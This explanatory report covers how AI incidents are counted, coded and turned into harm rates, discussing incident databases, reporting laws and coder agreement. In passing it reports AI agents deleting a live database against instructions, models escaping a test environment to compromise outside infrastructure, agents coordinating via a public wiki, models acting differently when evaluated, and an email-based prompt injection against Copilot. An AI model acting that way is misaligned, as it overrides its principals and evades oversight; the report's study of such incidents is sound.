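# AI incident counts and safety scores, and how to test whether a mitigation reduces harm

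## What safety indicators are for

An AI safety indicator is a number that stands for something nobody can observe directly, such as how safe an AI system is. The count of AI incidents in last year's news is one. So is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in a test, and so is the grade that a company gets on a safety report card. Much hangs on such numbers. For AI agents, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, traces deployment decisions, safety certifications and claims of legal compliance back to benchmark scores. (A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers.)

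People usually use AI incident counts and safety scores to answer one of three questions: how much harm is occurring, which of two systems or companies is safer, or whether a fix worked. Each question needs different data, so one number can't answer all three. Suppose a chatbot that answers health questions sometimes recommends too high a dose of a painkiller.

To find out how much harm is occurring, an investigator needs the number of people the bad advice injured, including those who never told anyone, because the known cases give only a minimum.

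An investigator can find out whether this chatbot is safer than a rival without knowing the total number of injuries. The investigator needs to compare injuries per conversation for the two products, among users who ask similar questions. The comparison is still valid if only one injury in fifty is reported, as long as that fraction is the same for both products. But if doctors mostly use one product and worried parents mostly use the other, the comparison is not valid even if every injury is counted.

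A fix worked if there was less harm than there would have been without it. Even a perfect record of injuries before and after the fix can't establish this, because the users and their questions may have changed in the meantime. With enough users, a developer can find out by giving the old version to a random half of them and the new version to the rest, even without knowing the total amount of harm.

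Drug regulators have run into the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database, AEMS, of reports of harm that followed the use of medicines. Visitors to its public dashboard must first accept a notice, which the Association of Immunization Managers quotes in *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. According to the notice, the reports alone cannot answer three questions nearly the same as those above: how often an event happens, whether that rate has changed, and which product has the higher rate. *FDA launching unified adverse event monitoring system*, by the law firm Reed Smith, reproduces the FDA's reasons: many events may go unreported, and the reports don't show how many people use the drug.

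### The basic terms

In the painkiller example, the chatbot's tendency to get doses wrong is a hazard, a condition that could plausibly lead to harm. It exists before anyone asks about a dose. A parent then asks, and the chatbot recommends double the safe dose for a child. If the parent reads the packet and gives the right amount, this is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the parent trusts the answer and the child ends up in hospital, it is an incident, an event in which an AI system contributed to actual harm.

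Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, which here could be the number of conversations in which somebody asks for a dose. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. If 10 million such conversations lead to 20 poisonings, the rate is 2 per million. If use then doubles and poisonings rise to 30, the count rises by half but the rate falls to 1.5 per million. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that a raw incident count mixes exposure, the harm rate and people's readiness to notice and report harm.

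The unit of exposure can change how serious a risk appears. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found 15,555 conversations about health and had another AI model rate the safety of the replies from 1 to 7. They called a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or lower. Depending on the country, between 20.6% and 26.3% of conversations were high-risk, but between 51.6% and 61.7% of users had received at least one high-risk reply.

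A mitigation is a change to a model, product or policy meant to reduce harm. For instance, a developer might have a chatbot look up every dose on the official label. A composite score combines several indicators into one number. A tester might average the chatbot's scores for answering dosage questions, refusing to help build weapons and responding well to suicidal users. That average can rise while the dosage score falls. HELM Safety, which *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines, is a composite score that averages five benchmarks.

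### What counts as an AI incident

No single definition of "AI incident" has won agreement. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has one that others often borrow. As Perset and Aranda (2024) set it out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

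- injury or harm to people's health, which includes mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is defined in the same way as an AI incident, except that the event or circumstance "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. According to the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, experts deliberated for more than 18 months on these definitions. The 2024 text still labels them drafts.

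Other definitions would classify the painkiller cases differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, accepts alleged harm and "near harm", so both the poisoned child and the parent who checked the packet could qualify. The EU AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which for health means death or serious harm. A hospital stay for liver damage would probably qualify, but a day of nausea would not. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, defines a "critical safety incident" in terms of catastrophic risk, loss of control and the theft of a model, so a single overdose would not count. The definition does include a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured.

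One reason to count near misses is that they give warning before anyone gets hurt. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include them in their working definition of an incident. International aviation rules go further and require investigators to look into near misses without assigning blame (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026). However, a total that mixes near misses with injuries no longer measures how much harm occurred.

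Even with a settled definition, it would be unclear where one incident ends and the next begins. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems. If the chatbot gives the same wrong dose to 500 families, counting faults gives one incident, while counting victims gives 500. Both methods are defensible, but their results can differ by orders of magnitude.

### Process, behaviour and outcome

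Indicators also differ in how close they come to measuring injury. A process indicator records whether a step was taken, such as whether the developer tested the chatbot on dosage questions before release or asked outside doctors to review the results. This is fairly easy to check, but it reveals little about whether the test was any good. Caban cites a study of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven of them. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks. A developer who ran that test would still satisfy an indicator that records only whether testing took place.

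An indicator of behaviour under test records how often the model misbehaved. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study that gave written patient cases to ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. The chatbot advised too little urgency in 51.6% of the clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of the cases that called only for care at home. Such results are far more informative than a record that a test took place, but they depend heavily on how the testers mark the answers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on the proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 graded how severe a failure was. On a pass-or-fail test, recommending a dose slightly above the limit counts the same as recommending a lethal one, which is one reason why halving a model's failure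 rate need not halve the harm.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, that most evaluations before release take place in controlled settings, while real users interact with a model in countless ways. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently with the public.

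Roy Chowdhury and Garimella avoid part of this problem because they rate replies to real people. When they also gave the judging model what each user had revealed in earlier conversations, such as an ulcer or an eating disorder, the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. About one in four conversations that had looked safe in isolation turned out to be unsafe for the person asking. A written test case includes such a history only if its author invents one. They still describe their ratings as measures of risk, not of realised harm. The transcripts do not show who followed the advice or fell ill.

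An outcome indicator records who got hurt. This is the information people ultimately care about, and it is the hardest to obtain. For example, the parents of a poisoned child may never tell the hospital that a chatbot was involved. Sidhu and colleagues observe that some harms, especially diffuse ones, escape the developer's own monitoring and surface only if the people affected speak up. The OECD, whose incident monitor works from press coverage, states on its *AI Incidents* page that incidents in the media and in academic publications are "likely to be only a small subset" of all incidents. Outcome data also arrives late, so a developer deciding whether to release a new model has none to look at. A record of zero injuries may only mean that few people used the product or that nobody was looking for injuries.

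### Reliability and validity

If someone steps on a bathroom scale three times in a minute and it reads 70, 74 and 67 kilograms, the scale has poor reliability because its repeated measurements disagree. If another scale reads 73 every time but the person weighs 70, its readings are reliable but wrong. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines the use of AI models as judges, associates random error with reliability and systematic error with validity.

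An incident database that misses the same share of injuries every year understates the total but still gives the right percentage change. Similarly, a scale that always reads three kilograms too high still shows whether a diet worked. The comparison becomes unreliable when the share of injuries recorded changes. If journalists suddenly take an interest in chatbots, for example, more injuries may be reported, and the count can rise even if the number of injuries doesn't.

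When a measurement is a judgment, reliability usually means agreement between raters. To check the AI model that sorted their conversations by topic, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had one author label 100 messages without seeing the model's answers. The labels matched in 82% of cases. About 17% would be expected to match by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: (0.82 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. High agreement is some reassurance, but the raters may still be measuring the wrong thing. Caban stresses that they can agree perfectly about a distorted input.

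A score's construct is the property it is supposed to measure, and its construct validity is how well it measures that property. An accurate bathroom scale measures weight, but anyone who reads it as a measure of fitness will misjudge a muscular athlete. Likewise, a multiple-choice exam on medicines may measure a chatbot's knowledge of doses very well but be a poor measure of whether it gives safe advice.

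Predictive validity is how well a score predicts what happens later in real use. For the bathroom scale, the test would be whether today's weight predicts next year's illness. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, came close to testing this for chatbots. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Some participants used one of three AI models from 2024, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than the control group's. Many users left out symptoms, and many did not take up the model's suggestion when it was right.

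A model could score above 80% on medical exam questions about conditions where the people using it scored below 20%, and across scenarios the exam results were largely uncorrelated with users' results. Replacing the participants with simulated patients did not improve the prediction much. Newer models may be better at getting people to supply missing details, so the gap is probably a different size in current products. The more lasting finding is that a test of a model's knowledge did not predict how well people would do with its help.

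### What AI borrows from older fields

Aviation, drug safety and road safety supply most of the tools for improving AI incident counts. The first tool is a case definition, a fixed rule for what counts. US federal rules define an aircraft accident as an occurrence between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left, in which someone dies or is seriously hurt or the aircraft takes substantial damage (eCFR). An injury counts as fatal only if death follows within 30 days (rule reprinted by CustomsMobile). Drug safety also separates events from their causes. In *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data*, the FDA's Dal Pan distinguishes an adverse event, which is any unexpected medical occurrence in a patient who took a medicine, from an adverse drug reaction, which the medicine caused. By that standard, a user who falls ill after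 asking a chatbot about painkillers has had an adverse event, but showing that the answer caused the illness takes further work. Road safety uses denominators, such as miles driven, to turn crash counts into rates. Aviation and drug safety also make some reports compulsory. Aircraft operators must notify US investigators of an accident immediately, under a neighbouring section of the eCFR, and drug manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, as CU Anschutz's guide *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* explains. Good reporting systems can come close to a full count. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the US are reported. But the FDA's notice shows that even compulsory reports do not yield a rate without a denominator. AI mostly lacks both compulsory reports and denominators. Mengesha and colleagues describe the existing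 duties to report AI incidents as narrow and fragmented, and the public counts rest largely on what journalists happened to write about.

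## How an event becomes a coded incident

Public incident counts depend on journalists, who never hear about much of the harm that AI systems do. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The earlier example, in which a parent gave a child double the safe dose of a painkiller on a chatbot's advice, would have to pass all six.

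Detection means that someone notices the harm. If the child is sick for two days and recovers, the parents may blame a stomach bug. If a hospital blood test shows an overdose, someone still has to connect it with an AI system (attribution), and a doctor is more likely to ask how much the child took than where the parent got the number. Then someone has to write the connection down, but the hospital notes may mention only a dosing error, and the parent may have deleted the conversation. Even a full record stays confidential until somebody takes it to a journalist, a lawyer or a regulator (disclosure). If a local paper in Brazil then runs the story in Portuguese, the database has to pick it up (capture). The story also has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope), and a catalogue limited to AI agents would probably exclude it.

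The pass rates in this table are invented, but they show how quickly successive filters remove cases. Each rate applies to the cases that passed the filter above it.

| Filter | Share that passes | Cases left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 50% | 500 |
| Attribution | 20% | 100 |
| Recording | 50% | 50 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 5 |
| Capture | 80% | 4 |
| Scope | 75% | 3 |

The reporting probability, the chance that a harmful event ends up in the record, is 0.3% here. Because the rates multiply, a change in any one of them changes the count in the same proportion. If hospitals began asking poisoned patients about chatbots and attribution rose from 20% to 40%, the database would show six cases instead of three, with no more poisonings than before. Even perfect capture by the database's staff would add less than one case.

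Now suppose ten people die in collisions with driverless taxis and nine of those deaths reach the database. The database would then contain three times as many taxi deaths as poisonings, although a hundred times as many poisonings occurred.

### Which harms get through

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an event is most likely to become a coded incident if it is sudden, dramatic, new and clearly caused by AI, and if it affects English speakers who complain loudly. For example, a US chatbot produces something shocking, the screenshot goes viral and the company apologises. Cases of algorithmic bias are less likely to be coded and may surface only through a lawsuit. Slow and diffuse harms are the least likely. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. Nobody can afford to sue, no journalist writes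 about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the pattern.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty from the editors' side. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The editors could not tell when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many of the children went into foster care. The scandal brought down a government and has one entry in the database. A scheme that hurt a tenth as many families might never have been recorded. Some harms have no identifiable victim even in principle. One entry concerns a finding that YouTube recommended more election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the election, and it is hard to say which of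 those viewers the videos harmed.

The cause of an incident is hard to establish, even for investigators who are looking for it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public reports usually lack the material needed to establish why an agent went wrong, such as its browsing history and written reasoning. The developer has that material but may still be unsure. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have done damage in combination. Paeth and colleagues add that blaming an AI system involves a claim about what would have happened without it, and sometimes nobody can know that, even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

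Companies are in the best position to record incidents, but a written account of harm can be used against them in court. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) says that many companies instead keep "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which never reach a public database.

### Three ways of collecting entries

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, which depends on volunteers. By the time Mengesha and colleagues counted, it had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors submit articles they happened to read, though some run keyword searches. Human editors then decide whether each article describes a new incident or one already in the database, so a story that fifty newspapers cover should count once. In 2024 the database held more than 3,000 reports on about 750 incidents. But the count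 still depends on the reading habits and spare time of a small group.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process that starts with a news service called Event Registry. The service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one uses a summary of each remaining event to classify it as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them replaces the event's original label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model uses three of the articles to fill in the country, the type of harm and the severity. Lastly, the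 software finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model checks whether the new event is the same as any of them. The page says this process yields around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another.

When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The two probably draw on much the same news, so most of the difference must come from how they process it. The choice of database therefore affects any study that uses them. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used three repositories to assemble 1,331 incidents involving children. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and 47 from the AI Incident Database.

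*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) presents a narrower catalogue, mostly of failures and security flaws in AI agents. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records, academic demonstrations and the press, and found 602 candidates. A curator reviewed every suspected duplicate and merged 115, which left 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record needs a working link and a verbatim quotation that supports it. The registry quarantines another 52 leads that lack such support and excludes them from all its statistics.

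The registry is most useful for separating harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but nobody documented harm to a customer. The registry includes both events but codes only the Replit case as realised harm. Of its 487 records, 184 (38%) involve realised harm, but the share depends heavily on how the event came to light. Harm occurred in 179 of the 202 attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 research demonstrations and responsibly disclosed flaws.

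A plain count of these records would therefore rise whenever security researchers worked harder. One independent research site is the first source for 75 of the 336 records in Kumar and colleagues' main analysis, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Kumar and colleagues say explicitly that their counts can't show how often agents fail. They also disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents. A second reviewer checked every record but could see the curator's labels, so the check doesn't measure how often two people working independently would have coded the records alike.

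### Duplicates and composite entries

A single database entry can cover part of an event or thousands of events. The OECD monitor can split one event into several entries because it adds new articles to an event for only four days. If a teenager dies and the family sues a year later, coverage of the lawsuit is likely to become a second incident, and coverage of the verdict a third. Mengesha and colleagues think this has a real effect on the totals, since articles about an incident often appear months or years later.

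Merging several events into one incident can hide how often a failure occurs. The AI Incident Database has separate entries for particular Tesla accidents, but also a single entry for a federal investigation prompted by more than a dozen fatal ones. For failures that repeat almost identically, its editors have proposed a category of "variants", which share the cause, the system and the kind of harm with a known incident. If a translation tool made the same sexist error for a million users, that would be one incident with many variants, most of which nobody would record.

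Some entries are composites, which describe a pattern rather than a single event. Mengesha and colleagues found three when they searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were reports of safety tests, and three were composites, including a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A language model estimated the number of harms behind each entry. Its total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all of it from two of the composites.

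In the OECD monitor, the same search gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed composites and duplicates, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Depending on the database and the counting unit, the rise between the two years is therefore threefold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or several thousandfold. None of these results from a miscount, but the rise from 8 to 77 mostly reflects how often newspapers returned to the subject.

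Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database with some double counting is probably a fair lower bound on harm, because so much goes unreported. That seems right for the total, but it is a less safe assumption for a narrow category such as deaths, where reporting may be fairly complete and a few duplicates could push the count above the true number.

Counts for past years also change as late coverage adds entries, so the most recent year usually looks lower than it eventually will. Before November 2024, the OECD monitor used older machine-learning techniques to identify incidents, and the OECD is now re-annotating that earlier material with its current method. Two people who chart the same years from downloads six months apart may therefore get different curves. The AI Incident Database offers dated snapshots, so readers can check a chart against the data behind it, but the OECD monitor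 allows downloads of only 100 results at a time.

### What companies must report by law

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps in news coverage, but the requirements for AI are new and provide almost no public data for counting incidents. The main requirements as of December 2026 are listed below.

| Law | Who must report | What | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | High-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
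| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | EU AI Office | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches, loss of control | State authorities | Starts in January 2027 |

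Nobody outside government can count these reports. Mengesha and colleagues found that the EU authorities have no mandate to combine or publish the reports they receive, and that neither state law requires public disclosure. Illinois has since passed a frontier-AI law that also covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

"High-risk" in the EU law refers to uses such as recruitment, policing and border control, and to safety components in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules for these systems, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains. The rules start to apply to the listed uses in 2027 and to the product components in 2028. It is less clear whether the reporting duty in Article 73 was formally postponed too, but it covers the same systems, so few reports are likely before those dates.

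California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). But a company can only report incidents it notices. OpenAI has asked California to amend the law so that developers must monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It made the request after one of its own models escaped from a test environment.

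Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, and events in 2026 have shown that its reporting threshold is uncertain. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI sent no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

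OpenAI did report that thousands of its agents had used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a noticeboard for several weeks. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this met the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. He suggests that a company might report anyway because, under the EU's Code of Practice for these models, which OpenAI signed, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The code also expects signatories to consider near misses when they reassess their risks, although the Act never mentions them.

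The DseWiki report would count as one incident in any tally, even though researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. The European Commission lacks a reliable total too, and in November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

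As for the poisoned child, the developer would have to hear about the case before it could report anything.

### Coding by type and severity

To be useful in statistics, an entry needs labels, such as the type and severity of harm. Assigning these labels is called coding, and it takes judgment. In one case that Jiao and colleagues coded, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. They coded the harm to the student as a loss of rights and freedoms because there was no bodily injury. Another coder might have chosen psychological harm. Their scheme allows only one code for harm to the individual, so the coder's choice determines which total includes the incident.

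Written definitions and worked examples reduce disagreement between coders but don't eliminate it. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators of the AI Incident Database still differed after repeated rounds of refinement, though less than before. Intangible harms are especially hard to code because it can be impossible to tell whether the harm occurred or only might have.

The usual measure of agreement between two coders is Cohen's kappa, which came up earlier with the ChatGPT health conversations. Its general formula is:

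κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned the same mix of labels at random. Suppose the reviewers rate ten incidents as minor (1), serious (2) or grave (3). Each uses "minor" four times, "serious" four times and "grave" twice, and they agree on six incidents. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36, so kappa is (0.60 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.38.

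Plain kappa treats a disagreement between "minor" and "serious" as no better than one between "minor" and "grave". For ordered ratings, researchers therefore often use a quadratic-weighted version:

weighted κ = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average squared distance between the two reviewers' ratings, and Dₑ is the average expected by chance. In this example, chance alone would put 48% of the pairs one level apart and 16% two levels apart, so Dₑ is 0.48 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 1.12. If all four disagreements are one level apart, Dₒ is 4 / 10 = 0.4 and weighted kappa is 0.64. If two of the four are instead two levels apart, between "minor" and "grave", Dₒ rises to 1.0 and weighted kappa drops to 0.11. Plain kappa is 0.38 in both cases.

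### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to code the entries of the AI Incident Database. Its charts have appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report, so the quality of the coding matters to people outside research. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study to check that quality. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently coded 10 incidents using the same instructions as the model. They rated severity separately for ten types of harm, placed each incident on the EU AI Act's scale from minimal to unacceptable risk, and sorted it by cause, domain and subdomain. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a label for each rating.

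Before that discussion, their weighted kappa was 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for EU risk level, which count as "fair" and "moderate" on the conventional scale MIT uses. Two coders on Jiao and colleagues' team each coded the same 150 incidents and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the category of harm. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, and the usual advice is to draw firm conclusions only when it is above 0.80. The tasks differ too much to compare the scores directly, but severity seems to be among the harder things to code.

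MIT then ran eight language models on the same 10 incidents and compared their answers with the consensus. On severity, cause and domain, several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. On EU risk level, four of the eight scored below zero, worse than expected from random labels. To fix this, the researchers had one of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, read the models' reasoning, especially where their answers differed from the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five schemes.

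This supports automated coding less than it appears to, because the clarifications came from errors on the same 10 incidents used for the test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new ones. With ten ratings per scheme, one changed answer on EU risk level, domain or subdomain also moves the exact-match rate by 10 percentage points. MIT plans a larger study and intends to keep a separate set of human-coded incidents for later checks. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because MIT compared the reviewers with each other but the models with the consensus, from which discussion had presumably removed some mistakes. A model could therefore agree with the consensus more often than the reviewers agreed with each other without being a better coder than either of them.

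Most importantly, the two human raters agreed only weakly, scoring 0.31, so their ratings aren't a firm standard for checking whether a model's severity ratings are right. Newer models may well rate severity more consistently, and Opus 4.6 already gave the same answer in 94% of repeated runs, but that consistency doesn't show that the ratings are correct.

### What a severity trend can bear

Coding errors can distort a trend even in a large sample, because they do not always cancel out. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 incidents in a year are truly severe, and that a model labels 80% of the severe incidents and 5% of the others as severe. It will label about 88 incidents as severe (40 correctly and 48 wrongly). If the true number doubles to 100 the next year and the total stays the same, the model will label 125 as severe, an increase of only 43%.

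Changing the model or its instructions can create a false trend. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 8% while the true number of severe incidents stays at 50, the model will label 116 incidents as severe, about a third more than before. A severity chart should therefore use one model and one set of instructions for every year. MIT intends to recode the whole database with its new set-up, which is the right approach, though it will change the figures for past years on the tracker's charts.

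If the coding stays fixed, a large and lasting change in the share of severe incidents across several hundred entries probably reflects a real change in the incidents that reach the database. A shift of a few percentage points could easily be noise, and agreement of 0.31 gives little reason to trust the rating of any single incident. Even a large change may come from what gets reported and recorded rather than from the harm itself. If journalists cover fewer embarrassing chatbot replies but keep reporting deaths, the average severity of recorded incidents will rise even if nothing has become more dangerous.

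## From incident counts to rates of harm

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly total had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD monitor, which collects news automatically, peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average was 326 a month. At that pace it adds about eleven times as many incidents a year as the AI Incident Database. Both series have risen steeply, but neither shows whether each use of an AI system has become more likely to cause harm.

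A count of incidents is the product of three quantities:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Suppose people have 10 million conversations about painkiller doses in a year, 100 per million end in a poisoning, and 0.3% of the poisonings reach a database. The database then records 10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.003 = 3 incidents. This calculation works only if each entry stands for one real event, so an analyst has to remove duplicates and composite entries first.

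Changes from one year to the next multiply in the same way. Since 362 / 233 is 1.55:

1.55 = change in exposure × change in harm rate × change in reporting probability

Any three changes that multiply to 1.55 fit the data. Every row of this table produces the same rise from 233 to 362:

| Exposure | Reporting probability | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up 20% | Unchanged | Up 29% |
| Up 55% | Unchanged | Unchanged |
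| Tripled | Unchanged | Down 48% |
| Tripled | Down 60% | Up 29% |

Chatbot use grew far more than 20% in 2025, so the top row is unlikely to describe chatbots. But the database also covers facial recognition, driverless cars and hiring software, which have no common unit of exposure. To calculate a rate, an analyst has to choose a narrower category than "AI incidents".

### The monitoring question

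Mengesha and colleagues start with a "monitoring question", which names a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. For the painkiller example, an analyst might ask: among UK children whose parents ask a chatbot for a dose, how many take more than the safe amount in a calendar year? Another analyst might count conversations instead of children, or only overdoses that led to a hospital stay. These questions have different answers, so writing the question out lets readers see which one the analyst chose. If a search of the incident databases turns up many near matches and hardly any full ones, the question is probably too narrow.

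The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm in two periods, using the best evidence available. There are four tiers:

1. Read the number directly from an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports.
2. Combine partial sources, such as a census and a survey, into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

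The weakest estimate sets the confidence in the final result. Incident databases supply a floor for harm.

The directions of the trends in exposure and in the harm rate then place the question in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm rate rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm rate falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

The labels describe only the direction of trends. A "Mitigating" harm can still injure more people every year if use grows faster than the rate falls. The label is also a little misleading, because a harm rate can fall without any mitigation, for example when a product attracts new users who ask easier questions. Mengesha and colleagues read the category as a sign that existing safeguards are working, but two trends can't establish that.

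They treat abstaining as a valid result, and they abstained on AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 from one year to the next, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall probably reflects changes in which organisations contributed data. Nobody had a count of attempted attacks, so exposure was also unknown.

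### The self-harm case

The main worked example again concerns chatbots that encourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fail to discourage them. Exposure is the number of conversations in which US users seek support on these subjects. Each conversation with a bad response counts as harm, even if no injury follows.

No source gives the number of such conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues estimated it from several. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the US, and ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms fell from about 75% to about 60% over that period. For January 2024, this gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million weekly US users of all such systems. The estimate for December 2025 is 243 million.

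OpenAI reported that around 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Applying that rate to everyone gives about 50,000 conversations a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 a week at the end of 2025. The totals are roughly 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's test results for successive default models. They assumed that chatbots responded badly in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October.

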